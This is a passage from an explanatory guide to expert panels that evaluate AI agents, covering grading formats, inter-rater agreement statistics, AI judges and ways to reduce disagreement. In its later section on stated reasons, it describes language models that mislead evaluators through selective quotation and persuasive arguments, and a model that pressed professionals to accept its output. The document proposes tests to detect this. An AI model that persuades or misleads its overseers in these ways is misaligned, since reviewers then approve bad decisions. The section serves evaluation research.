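
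### Whole answers or single sentences

Showing experts one piece of an answer at a time can also keep an overall impression out of the grades. Bologna and colleagues tested this method, which an earlier version of their paper calls LongQAEval. They used 100 questions from real patients, each answered once by a physician and once by each of two older language models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three physicians rated each answer both as a whole and one highlighted sentence at a time, for up to six sentences. They judged whether the text was correct and relevant, and whether it communicated risks.

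| Agreement between physicians (1 is perfect) | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

The ranges reflect two ways of combining the sentence grades. Grading sentence by sentence improved agreement on correctness but greatly reduced it on relevance. This makes sense because an expert can usually check a factual sentence by itself, while its relevance depends on the rest of the answer. A missing warning isn't in any sentence, which may be why agreement on risks was low either way.

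Grading an answer sentence by sentence took about twice as long as grading it whole (460 seconds compared with 239). But rating three sentences instead of six cut the time to about that of grading the whole answer, and the results correlated above 0.8 with those from rating six.

The method also changed the ranking. When the raters judged whole answers, the physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness, well below GPT-4 (0.92) and Llama (0.93). Sentence by sentence, the physicians scored 0.99, GPT-4 0.98 and Llama 0.93. The physicians had written the shortest answers, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers mistook length for correctness. That is plausible, but a short answer may also leave out something important, which a rater who sees one sentence at a time can't penalise. A panel could therefore have experts check an agent's factual statements one by one, and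 grade its decision and omissions on the whole case.

### Machine Basic Training

The fullest example of a grading system for agents comes from air traffic control. NATS, which trains and employs controllers in the UK, gives new trainees a five-month basic course that follows the regulator's requirements. Carvell and colleagues worked with NATS instructors and serving controllers to adapt the course's practical tests for AI agents, and called the result Machine Basic Training. Developers can practise on about 30 simulated exercises, while the test exercises are held back, as they are for human trainees.

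In a test, the agent controls simulated air traffic in three 30-minute runs. An instructor watches and grades it on safety, controlling (how well it directs aircraft), planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. The researchers left out communication and human factors, two competencies from the human course. The grades are "fully achieved", "mostly achieved" (some minor errors), "partly achieved" (significant errors and cause for concern) and "not achieved" (major errors or a lack of technique).

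The instructor also has to justify each grade in writing. A certified assessor then reads the reports from all three runs and judges each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no pass mark. The assessor looks into every grade below "fully achieved" and will usually forgive a small isolated error, but may fail an agent for a pattern of small errors. An agent must be satisfactory in every competency to pass, so good coordination can't make up for unsafe control, as it could if the grades were averaged.

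To test whether instructors grade consistently, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 recorded scenarios, some controlled by human trainees and some by agents. The average Spearman correlation between instructors was 0.59, and Kendall's W, which measures how similarly a whole group ranks the same items, was 0.64. Both equal 1 when everyone produces the same order. Randomly shuffling the scores clearly lowered agreement, so the result was not due to chance. Instructors were about as consistent on agents as on trainees, which is some reassurance that a form designed for people also works for machines. Still, with a correlation of 0.59, a different instructor would often have graded a run differently, and the procedure as described has only one instructor grade each run. The researchers report no similar test of the assessor's final verdicts.

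They assessed two prototype agents. Hawk follows rules drawn from training materials and interviews with experts. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for safe and efficient routes.

| Agent and date of test | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
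| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

Neither agent passed. The verdicts differ between competencies, which suggests that the halo effect did not overwhelm the grading. The written comments also gave the developers information that grades alone could not. In January the assessor noted that Hawk did not always seem to consider the bigger picture, so its developers changed it to identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August the assessor found its planning satisfactory.

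The assessor failed Falcon on safety even though it always kept aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, as the exercises required. Falcon would have received a perfect score on a count of outcomes. It failed because in several situations it had not ensured safety, which in this course means that aircraft would remain apart even if the controller gave no further instructions. Suppose that one aircraft needs to climb through the path of another. A controller who lets it climb and plans to turn it away in two minutes may never lose separation, but is relying on the radio working and the pilot responding promptly. Stopping the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft would keep them apart without relying on a later instruction. Over 90 minutes of simulated traffic, a controller who takes the riskier approach could easily be lucky enough to keep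 every aircraft apart.

Once experts have explained a standard like this, a computer may be able to check whether decisions meet it. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath et al., 2026) describes Mallard, an agent designed to simulate every plan before acting on it. One simulation assumes that communication fails and that aircraft follow their last instructions for 15 minutes. A panel could use a test like this to find unsafe instructions and save the instructors' time for things that are harder to specify.

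### Do instructors favour the technique they teach?

Falcon's low grades for controlling are more open to doubt. Carvell and colleagues say Hawk scored higher for controlling in the individual runs partly because experts had helped shape its solutions, so instructors recognised its technique. Falcon tended to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones. An instructor might mark it down because its methods were worse, or only because they were unfamiliar.

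Evidence suggests that air traffic controllers prefer their own style even when safety is equal. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) recorded how 16 experienced controllers solved simulated conflicts between aircraft, then showed them solutions presented as automated advice. Some were replays of the controller's own solution, and others were a colleague's contrasting solution, which was also workable and safe. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more strongly and responded to them faster.

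Controllers still rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions, according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page about the follow-up project. Westin, Borst and Hilburn's *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* reports a smaller difference in the follow-up, where nine trainees accepted 77.8% of advice in their own style and 66.7% of the rest. With 36 pieces of advice in all, the difference was not statistically significant. A group of experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, and some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. Accepting advice during a simulation is also a different task from grading a recorded run, so these studies make a bias among instructors plausible but don't show how large it is.

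A preference for taught technique isn't always a bias, either. Controllers hand traffic over to one another, so an efficient route may be worse if the next controller can't understand what the last one was doing. Kent and colleagues note that optimised routes can look "erratic or robotic" to controllers, and that such manoeuvres are harder to express in standard radio phrases.

Organisers can ask instructors first whether the agent's method would work safely and then, separately, whether it follows taught technique. If an instructor marks down an unfamiliar method, the form should require them to say what could go wrong, as the safety comments on Falcon do by naming a specific danger. Including runs by competent controllers who trained elsewhere would also help. If instructors mark those down too, the grades partly measure how closely a run follows the local course.

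The same concern applies to Hawk's improvement. Its developers revised it in response to the assessor's comments and then apparently tested it on the same three exercises. The August verdicts may show that Hawk had become better at controlling traffic, better at those exercises, or better at doing what the instructors like to see. New exercises and instructors from another college would help distinguish these possibilities.

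## Measuring agreement and finding its causes

Once the ratings are in, organisers usually calculate how far the experts agreed. Several statistics can measure this, and the same ratings can look almost unanimous on one and barely better than chance on another.

### Two experts from the invented panel

If we treat each grade as an approval or a rejection, two experts from the invented panel each approve 184 of the 200 decisions and reject 16.

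| | Second expert approves | Second expert rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert approves | 174 | 10 | 184 |
| First expert rejects | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Total | 184 | 16 | 200 |

The two experts give the same verdict on 180 of the 200 decisions, so their percent agreement is 90%. This measure is easy to understand, but it is high for any two people who approve nearly everything. If each expert approved 92% of decisions at random, both would approve 84.64% (0.92 × 0.92) and both would reject 0.64% (0.08 × 0.08), so they would agree about 85.3% of the time.

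Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The formula, which *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* sets out, is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For this pair, kappa is (0.90 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853) = 0.32.

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. For two categories, that estimate is twice the share of approvals times the share of rejections, which here is 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.147. AC1 is therefore (0.90 − 0.147) ÷ (1 − 0.147) = 0.88.

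The two coefficients diverge on lopsided ratings because they estimate chance agreement differently. As approval becomes more common, kappa's chance term rises towards 1, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. AC1's chance term falls towards 0 because Gwet assumes that experts guess only on hard cases, and that few cases were hard if nearly all the ratings are the same. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports Gwet's objection that kappa lets chance agreement go as high as 1, when it should never exceed 0.5. In the paper's data on real diagnoses, one pair of raters assessing schizoid personality disorder got a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 from the same ratings.

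Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. For a panel whose job is to catch bad decisions, kappa often gives a more useful warning in this situation than AC1, which *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) presents as the better measure. In the table below, each expert's approval rate stays at 92%, and only the decisions they reject change.

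| Rejections that the two experts share | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 of 16 | 90% | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| None | 84% | −0.09 | 0.81 |

Two experts who never reject the same decision can still have an AC1 of 0.81. This score reflects fairly well how often they give the same verdict, but it is a poor measure of whether they can identify the same bad decisions. Kappa measures that much better.

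Organisers can avoid most of this argument by publishing the four counts. Of the 184 decisions that one expert approves, the other approves 174, or 95%. Of the 16 that one expert rejects, the other rejects only 6, or 38%. So one expert's rating is a good guide to the other's here only when it is an approval.

Verbal labels for agreement can also mislead. Landis and Koch's widely used scale labels a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and one above 0.80 "almost perfect", although they acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying these labels to AC1. A developer who did so could describe the agreement between these two experts as "almost perfect" when their kappa is only "fair".

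### More grades and more raters

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, so on a four-grade scale a split between "optimal" and "acceptable" counts as much as one between "optimal" and "harmful". Weighted kappa penalises larger gaps more. With quadratic weights, a common choice, a gap of one grade counts 1, two grades 4 and three grades 9. These weights treat the grades as evenly spaced, as a mean grade does. They also give a split between "optimal" and "acceptable" the same weight as one between "acceptable" and "inadequate", although only the second affects the approval rate. A panel that reports a weighted kappa for the whole scale should therefore also report an ordinary kappa for approval and rejection.

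Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, different kinds of scale, and missing data, so it suits a panel in which one expert ran out of time after 140 decisions or each expert graded a different subset.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the decisions. The rest comes from differences between raters and from inconsistency. Readers can learn little from a published ICC unless they know which version it is. A single-rater ICC measures the reliability of one expert's grades, while an average-rater ICC measures the reliability of the whole panel's mean grade, which can be far higher. An absolute-agreement ICC is lower if one expert is always a grade stricter than another, but a consistency ICC is unaffected.

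| Statistic | When it fits | Value for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | As a plain description, next to the counts | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered categories | 0.32 |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered grades | 0.32 (same as kappa with two categories) |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Several raters, missing ratings | 0.32 |
| ICC, single rater | Numerical grades, or planning the size of a panel | 0.32 |
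| Gwet's AC1 | How often verdicts match when ratings are lopsided | 0.88 |

Ordinary correlation is missing from the table because it does not measure agreement. If one expert always gives one grade lower than another, their grades correlate perfectly but never match.

All these statistics depend on the cases as well as the experts. If the 200 decisions are all of similar quality, small personal quirks will determine how the experts rank them, and reliability will be low. The same experts would look more reliable on a set that included some obviously terrible decisions.

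### What averaging does to reliability

One expert's grades may be unreliable while the average of several is quite dependable, because individual quirks partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates by how much. If a single rater's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the invented panel, with r = 0.32 and five experts, the formula gives 1.6 ÷ 2.28 = 0.70. If five other experts of the same kind graded the same 200 decisions, their average grades would correlate with the first panel's at about 0.70. The formula assumes that the raters are interchangeable and make independent mistakes. The five pharmacists' mistakes were not independent, because they all learned their doses from the same faulty table.

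Averaging across raters can explain some agreement figures that seem contradictory. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert had 31 clinicians check AI summaries of 30 hospital discharge letters. The median kappa between two clinicians was 0.36, but the ICC was 0.945. The researchers attribute the difference partly to lopsided answers, since clinicians nearly always answered "yes" to questions about layout. But if the ICC describes the average of all 31 raters, averaging would account for almost the whole gap, because under the Spearman-Brown formula a reliability of 0.36 for one rater becomes 0.95 for the average of 31. The clinicians also gave each summary an overall grade, with an ICC of 0.776. If that too describes the average of 31 people, the reliability of one clinician's overall grade is only about 0.10, which is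 the figure a hospital would need if it planned to rely on a single reviewer.

### Why an AI judge can seem to agree better than the experts

Developers increasingly use an AI judge, a language model that grades answers in place of a person, and check it against a panel. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* compared an AI judge with the 16 experts mentioned earlier, practising managers who graded a model's recommendations in ten business scenarios on four five-point scales. The managers' rankings correlated with one another at only 0.158 on average (pairs ranged from −0.24 to 0.88). The AI judge's rankings correlated with the managers' average at 0.715. The paper concludes that the judge follows the experts' collective opinion more consistently than any single expert follows another.

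The 0.158 and the 0.715 are not comparable, because the first describes agreement between one manager and another, and the second describes agreement between the judge and the average of 16 managers. By the Spearman-Brown formula, that average has a reliability of about 0.75, so it is much more reliable than any one manager's ratings. A seventeenth manager, no more reliable than the rest, would be expected to correlate with it at about 0.34 (the square root of 0.158 × 0.75). A judge that correlates with the average at 0.715 would correlate with a typical individual manager at only about 0.33.

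| Compared with | A typical manager | The AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| One manager | 0.158 | about 0.33 |
| The average of 16 managers | about 0.34 | 0.715 |

These estimates are rough because each rater gave only 40 grades and the managers were not truly interchangeable. They suggest that averaging produced much, but not all, of the gap between 0.158 and 0.715. The judge seems closer than a typical manager to the managers' shared view, but that does not make it the better expert. Its score measured agreement with the managers' average, so spotting a flaw that all 16 managers had missed would have lowered it.

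The judge also graded much more harshly than the managers, a difference that correlation doesn't measure. Its mean grade was 3.53, compared with 4.58 for the managers, and it came within one point of their average on only 57.5% of the grades. If approval began at 4, the managers would have approved many recommendations that the judge rejected. The managers' grades were also bunched near the top of the scale, which probably helps explain why they correlated so poorly.

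Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) avoid this mistake in *What Users Cannot See*. Two clinically trained annotators graded 60 chatbot replies to people in distress. On whether a reply endorsed the person's view of events, the annotators' agreement with each other had a weighted kappa of 0.40, while two AI judges' agreement with the annotators' average had kappas of 0.63 and 0.65. Chi and colleagues say that averaging the annotators' grades can cause this difference and that the figures do not show the judges outperforming the people. On how soothing the replies were, the annotators agreed with each other (0.80) more than either judge agreed with their average (0.67 and 0.72).

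Comparing an AI judge with individual experts is fairer. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise to compare pairs of AI-written research reports. Five people judged each of the ten pairs. The AI judge agreed with individual experts on 68% of judgments, while two experts agreed with each other on 58%.

A judge could achieve even this result without special insight. Suppose that in each pair, 70% of experts prefer the same report. Two random experts will then agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while a judge that always picks the more popular report will agree with a random expert 70% of the time. The actual judge's advantage is about what we would expect if it reliably picked the majority's choice, and it did match the majority on eight of the ten pairs.

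### Two clinicians with different standards

A kappa shows how much experts disagree but not why, though the rating counts sometimes give a clue. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) deleted half of the user's last message from medical conversations and tested whether AI models noticed the gap. A good response would ask a question or express uncertainty rather than give a confident answer. Two independent clinicians graded the same 50 responses without knowing which model had written them.

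The two clinicians agreed on 74% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.47 and an AC1 of 0.50. The two experts from the invented panel agree more often (90%) but have a lower kappa (0.32) because they approve nearly everything. The clinicians approved 52% and 70% of the responses, so less agreement was expected by chance, and kappa and AC1 are nearly equal. Afrasyab attributes part of the modest kappa to lopsided ratings, but kappa is only 0.03 below AC1, so lopsidedness can explain little of it.

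The published percentages imply that the clinicians disagreed on 13 responses. In 11 of these, the more lenient clinician approved the response and the stricter one rejected it. If carelessness were the cause, the disagreements would probably have divided more evenly. The clinicians seem instead to have seen much the same things but applied different thresholds for acceptability. Better examples of borderline responses might have brought their ratings closer together.

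With so few raters, measured agreement also depends heavily on who they are. Afrasyab, a physician who also graded the responses, had a kappa of 0.88 with the stricter clinician and 0.59 with the more lenient one. A study with only Afrasyab and the stricter clinician would have reported excellent agreement.

### Where disagreement comes from in HealthBench

The largest study of the causes of disagreement is *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). HealthBench is a collection of medical conversations that OpenAI published for testing AI models. Physicians judged whether a model's response met a written criterion, such as seeking more context or referring emergencies. The study analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one response paired with one criterion.

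The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They answered "yes" 77% of the time, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35%. Kappa is therefore a little under 0.4, not far above that of the invented pair.

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance in the answers, meaning how much they varied between "yes" and "no", among its possible sources.

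| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| The physician | 2.4% |
| The criterion | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The physician's share, 2.4%, reflects some physicians being generally stricter than others. It is small, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. But it still corresponds to a standard deviation of six to seven percentage points in how often physicians say "yes". These differences average out over 186 people but may not over five.

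The criterion's share mostly reflects that some criteria are harder to meet than others, which can be true even when raters agree. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement itself, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it, depending on the method.

The remaining 81.8% can include real differences between cases as well as disagreement among physicians, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the case itself. If one response meets a criterion and another doesn't, and every physician agrees about both, the difference between the responses still ends up in this residual. Borgohain and Mariathas nonetheless largely treat the residual as disagreement. They describe it as a mixture of noise from physicians reacting differently to particular cases and noise from the same physician answering differently on different days.

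A rough calculation splits the residual, which is 82% of the total variance, into physicians' disagreement about the same case and differences between responses that they agreed on. For yes-or-no answers, the variance within cases is half the rate at which two raters disagree. Two physicians grading the same case disagreed about 22% of the time, which gives a variance of 0.11, or 61% of the total of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for general strictness leaves about 58% for disagreement, so the residual's other 23 percentage points or so come from differences between responses.

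We can't divide the 58 points any further with this data. Most cases (94.1%) had exactly two graders, and no physician graded the same case twice. When two physicians disagree, there is no majority, so we can't tell whether physicians in general disagree about the case or one of the two misread it. A case that 90% of physicians would pass will split a random pair 18% of the time, while a pair will agree half the time on a case that divides physicians evenly. Five raters would distinguish these two kinds of case much better, because they would all agree on an evenly divided case only about 6% of the time.

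### Borderline answers and missing context

Physicians disagreed most about middling responses. They disagreed on 1.9% of cases where more than 94% of a response's grades were "yes", and on 38.5% where fewer than half were. Some of this pattern is automatic, because the quality measure uses the same grades, and a split between two physicians pulls a response towards the middle. When Borgohain and Mariathas excluded the case in question from the quality measure, the effect remained but explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement. Even a modest effect of this kind would matter for the invented panel, in which 80% of ratings are on either side of the cut.

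Missing information had a clearer effect. For 8,526 cases, other physicians had separately labelled the conversation by the kind of uncertainty in it.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while uncertainty in medical knowledge itself made no detectable difference. Perhaps physicians readily agree that a good response to an unsettled question admits the uncertainty, but make different assumptions about the patient when facts are missing.

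If disagreement on the unclear cases fell to 13.2%, the overall rate for these 8,526 cases would drop from about 19% to about 13%, or by nearly a third. That reduction is substantial, though Borgohain and Mariathas call the effect small because it explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. However, missing context may not be the cause, because nobody assigned it at random. Disagreement was highest (30.0%) for the group of criteria about seeking context, which may be harder to apply and may come up more often where context is missing.

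Little else helped to predict where physicians would disagree. Disagreement rates did not differ significantly between any two medical specialties. A model that used features such as the length of the response and the wording of the criterion did only slightly better than chance, and one that used the full text did no better. Organisers therefore probably can't identify most contested cases in advance, and will have to find them by having several experts grade the same cases.

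### Experts who disagree with themselves

An expert who grades the same decision twice may give two different grades. This inconsistency limits how well experts can agree with each other, because someone whose own grades vary can't consistently match anyone else's. It may account for much of the unexplained disagreement in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. On that basis, Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that this inconsistency could account for 20% to 40% of the unexplained disagreement, but without repeated grades that is a guess.

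Few studies of AI outputs ask the same person to grade an output more than once. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, note that existing benchmarks for generated text have no data on whether human raters agree with themselves. They tested three AI judges by running each one three times with the same instructions. The judges' alphas across their own runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 when they decided whether a summary was consistent with its source. When they chose the better of two conversations, even the most consistent judge gave the same answer in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

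The organisers can easily measure each expert's self-consistency by asking them to rate 20 of the 200 decisions again a few weeks later, in a different order. Experts may remember some of the decisions, so the result will slightly overstate their consistency. If the experts often contradict themselves, the organisers should check for fatigue or unclear grades before concluding that the experts hold different views.

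### Ways to reduce disagreement

Adding raters makes the average grade of each decision more reliable. With a single-rater reliability of 0.32, a panel needs nine experts to reach 0.80. Some fields would need more. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reports single-rater reliabilities of 0.19 to 0.23 from several studies of grant applications, although another study found 0.80. At 0.2, it takes 16 raters to reach 0.80. (The air traffic control instructors, with an average correlation of 0.59, would need only three.)

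Adding cases doesn't make any one decision's grade more reliable, but it improves the estimates of the approval rate and kappa. The invented pair's kappa of 0.32 is based on six shared rejections. With four it would be 0.18, and with eight it would be 0.46. Organisers who want to identify bad decisions would do better to spend their money on more raters per decision, while those who only want an overall approval rate will usually do better to spend it on more cases.

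Giving experts clearer information and instructions is often cheaper than either. In the study by Deschepper and colleagues, clinicians agreed least about medication, partly because the AI's instructions included the phrase "show temporary medication", which the clinicians interpreted differently when checking whether the summary had followed it. Afrasyab found that some of the shortened messages were still answerable and that others were requests to rewrite a text, for which expressing uncertainty made little sense. Four AI judges were unanimous on 88% of verdicts when something important was missing, but on only 56% for the rewriting and administrative tasks. Organisers can find such problems by having the experts grade 20 practice cases and explain every disagreement.

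Organisers should not always fill in missing facts, though. If the agent will have to work with incomplete files, the panel should see how it handles them. The organisers can still tell the experts whether the agent could have asked for the missing fact, so that no expert has to guess.

Discussion reliably makes experts agree more, but this is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. In one study, 13 physicians reviewed the hospital records of patients who had suffered serious adverse events, then discussed them in pairs. Partners agreed more closely after talking, but the discussions did not make the reviews more reliable overall. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* describes the same pattern in earlier research on peer review. Reviewers in the same group agreed more after discussing a submission, but separate groups discussing the same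 submission agreed no more than before, and often less. Each group may have settled on the view of whoever spoke first or most confidently.

*Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories* provides evidence on the other side. Raters classifying research papers for a review agreed 45% of the time before discussion and 88% afterwards. The researchers say that discussion corrected mistakes and misreadings while leaving true disagreements in place. That is plausible when someone can point to the relevant sentence, but it is less clear that discussion helps when experts have read the file correctly and weigh the risks differently. The 88% also measures agreement among people who had talked to each other, so it can't show whether another group would have reached the same answers.

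Discussion may also change fewer final decisions than participants expect. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion changed the funding outcome for only 10% to 13% of grant proposals, even though reviewers' scores moved closer together.

A panel that plans to discuss cases should record each expert's independent grades first. The experts can then discuss their disagreements and say whether they changed their minds because of a fact they had missed or because a colleague persuaded them. The organisers should calculate reliability from the independent grades and publish the revised grades separately. To find out whether discussion made the grades more reliable, they can divide a larger panel into two groups that discuss the same cases separately, and compare the results.

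### Keeping disagreement as a result

Many studies resolve the remaining splits by adjudication, in which a senior expert or a majority vote decides the final grade. This is sometimes necessary, because a hospital must either prescribe a drug or not, but it makes a contested decision look the same as one that everybody approved. If 60% of qualified experts would approve a decision, a panel of five will approve it by majority vote about 68% of the time, so another panel could easily return the opposite verdict.

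Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping the full set of labels, so that readers can tell whether a model was wrong or agreed with a minority of physicians. This matters most where several decisions are defensible. If two of five experts consistently reject an agent's plans because they think it treats too aggressively, a hospital with a more cautious approach would want to know. Knowing which kinds of case divide experts may also be useful, for example if the agent refers those cases to a person.

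The argument for keeping disagreement is weaker when a rater has been careless, because a mistake may then be reported as a "minority view". Organisers can partly separate mistakes from considered dissent by asking dissenting experts for their reasons and checking whether they give the same grade again. A reasonable compromise is to publish how many decisions received five approvals, four, three and so on, along with whatever final verdict the study needs.

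### Why agreement does not show that a decision was right

If both experts in the invented panel had reversed every approval and rejection, their percent agreement, kappa, alpha, ICC and AC1 would not change. These statistics don't use information about which decisions were good, so they cannot show that the experts were right.

The panel's ratings can show that the experts must often have been wrong. Under the usual assumptions of measurement theory, the correlation between a set of grades and the truth can't exceed the square root of the grades' reliability. That limit is about 0.57 for one expert in the invented panel and about 0.84 for the average of five. The true correlations could be much lower if the experts share mistakes.

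Perfect consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Haldar and Hockenmaier set their AI judges to always give the same answer to the same question. The judges matched human labels slightly less well than a majority vote of three inconsistent runs did.

Unanimity among several raters is more informative, but it can still mislead. In Afrasyab's study, all four AI judges approved 31 of the 50 responses, but the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those, and the more lenient one rejected 16%. The ratings alone can't show which clinician was right.

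## Testing whether the stated reasons earn the ratings

Experts who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake, because they all read the same stated reasons. If those reasons make a bad decision look sound, they may mislead the whole panel, and adding raters won't help much.

### How reasons can raise a rating

Suppose an agent recommends the wrong drug and explains its choice. An expert may credit the agent with competence because the explanation is clear and professional. Length can have the same effect, as it seems to have done when the physicians in the study by Bologna and colleagues graded whole answers. A confident tone suggests that the agent has considered the alternatives. The expert can't determine from any of these qualities whether the drug suits the patient.

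Selective evidence is harder for raters to resist because every sentence can be true. An agent may cite three findings that favour its decision and omit the one that counts against it, as AMIE did in its note on the patient with abdominal pain.

Checking also takes effort, and the stated reasons influence what an expert checks. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave evaluators three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of several thousand words. Nobody could read the whole passage that quickly, so the evaluators had to rely partly on the model's argument. Some arguments quoted the passage selectively, which made judging harder even for evaluators who looked up the quotations. An expert with a long patient file and 40 more cases to grade is in a similar position.

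### When a higher rating is earned

An expert may rate a decision higher after reading the reasons because they mention a test result the expert had overlooked, in which case the new rating is better informed. A rise in ratings therefore does not by itself show that the reasons misled anyone. Reasons can also expose a bad decision if they are inconsistent or omit an obvious risk.

Organisers need to look at good and bad decisions separately to tell whether the stated reasons inform experts or only persuade them. The true approval rate is the share of good decisions that experts approve, and the false approval rate is the share of bad decisions that they approve. Informative reasons widen the gap between the two rates. If both rates rise by the same amount, the experts have become more lenient without getting better at telling good decisions from bad ones.

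Suppose that the organisers of the invented panel run this test and get the following result.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Good decisions approved | 95% | 96% |
| Bad decisions approved | 50% | 80% |
| Gap | 45 points | 16 points |

Seeing the reasons barely changes how the experts rate good decisions, since they would have approved nearly all of them anyway. But it leads them to approve three of every five bad decisions they would otherwise have rejected. This makes approval weaker evidence that a decision is good. A good decision is 1.9 times as likely as a bad one to be approved without reasons, but only 1.2 times as likely with them.

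These reasons also raise a bad agent's approval rate more than a good one's. If 5% of one agent's decisions were bad and 40% of another's were, experts who saw no reasons would approve about 93% of the better agent's decisions and 77% of the worse agent's. With reasons, they would approve about 95% and 90%. The difference a buyer sees would shrink from 16 percentage points to less than 6.

### How to run the test

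The organisers can start by choosing at random which experts see the reasons for each decision. In the invented panel, two or three of the five could see them while the others grade without them. Every decision then gets both kinds of grade, and no expert has to grade the same decision twice. All five still need the same facts, including any that only the reasons mention.

Randomly withholding the reasons shows how much they raise the approval rate, and it doesn't require knowing which decisions were right. To learn whether the increase is justified, the organisers have to plant some decisions they already know to be right or wrong. They could take 80 old cases with a settled answer, attach a wrong decision to 40 and a right one to the other 40, and have the agent's own model write the most convincing reasons it can for each. The wrong decisions should resemble mistakes the agent makes, because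 experts will spot absurd ones whatever reasons accompany them.

With five experts, 40 wrong decisions produce 200 ratings, about 100 with reasons and 100 without. That is enough to detect a rise in false approval from 50% to 80%. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, the organisers would need nearly 400 ratings in each condition, and somewhat more in practice because ratings of the same decision tend to be alike. They should tell the experts that the set contains deliberate errors, without saying which or how many, and leave the planted cases out of the agent's approval rate. The warning will probably make the experts more careful than usual, so the measured false approval rate may be too low. (The organisers can later use the same two rates to correct the panel's approval rate for the experts' mistakes.)

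Each expert could also grade a decision twice, before and after seeing the reasons. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a three-stage version of this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 27 people difficult visual puzzles and recorded their answers and confidence before any help, after seeing an AI's answer, and after seeing its explanation.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
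|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Mean confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy by 12 points. Confidence increased only after Cohen and colleagues revealed the explanation, which did not improve accuracy further. If they had revealed the answer and the explanation together, the explanation might have got credit for the improvement in accuracy.

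Grading before and after experts read the reasons takes fewer ratings than random withholding, because each expert serves as their own comparison. It also shows which grades the reasons changed. However, experts may be reluctant to change a grade they have already given, so the method can underestimate how much the reasons would sway someone who read them before grading. A panel that lets experts question the agent should also record a grade before the conversation begins. The D^3 Institute at Harvard describes research in which professionals tried to validate a model's output and the model responded by trying to persuade them to accept it.

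Finally, the organisers can have a model write the strongest objections to a decision and show them to the experts. An expert who reads only the case for a decision may never think of the fact that would show it to be wrong. But objections can also mislead experts into rejecting good decisions, so the organisers need to check the effect of the objections on planted good decisions as well as bad ones.

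### Results from people who are not experts

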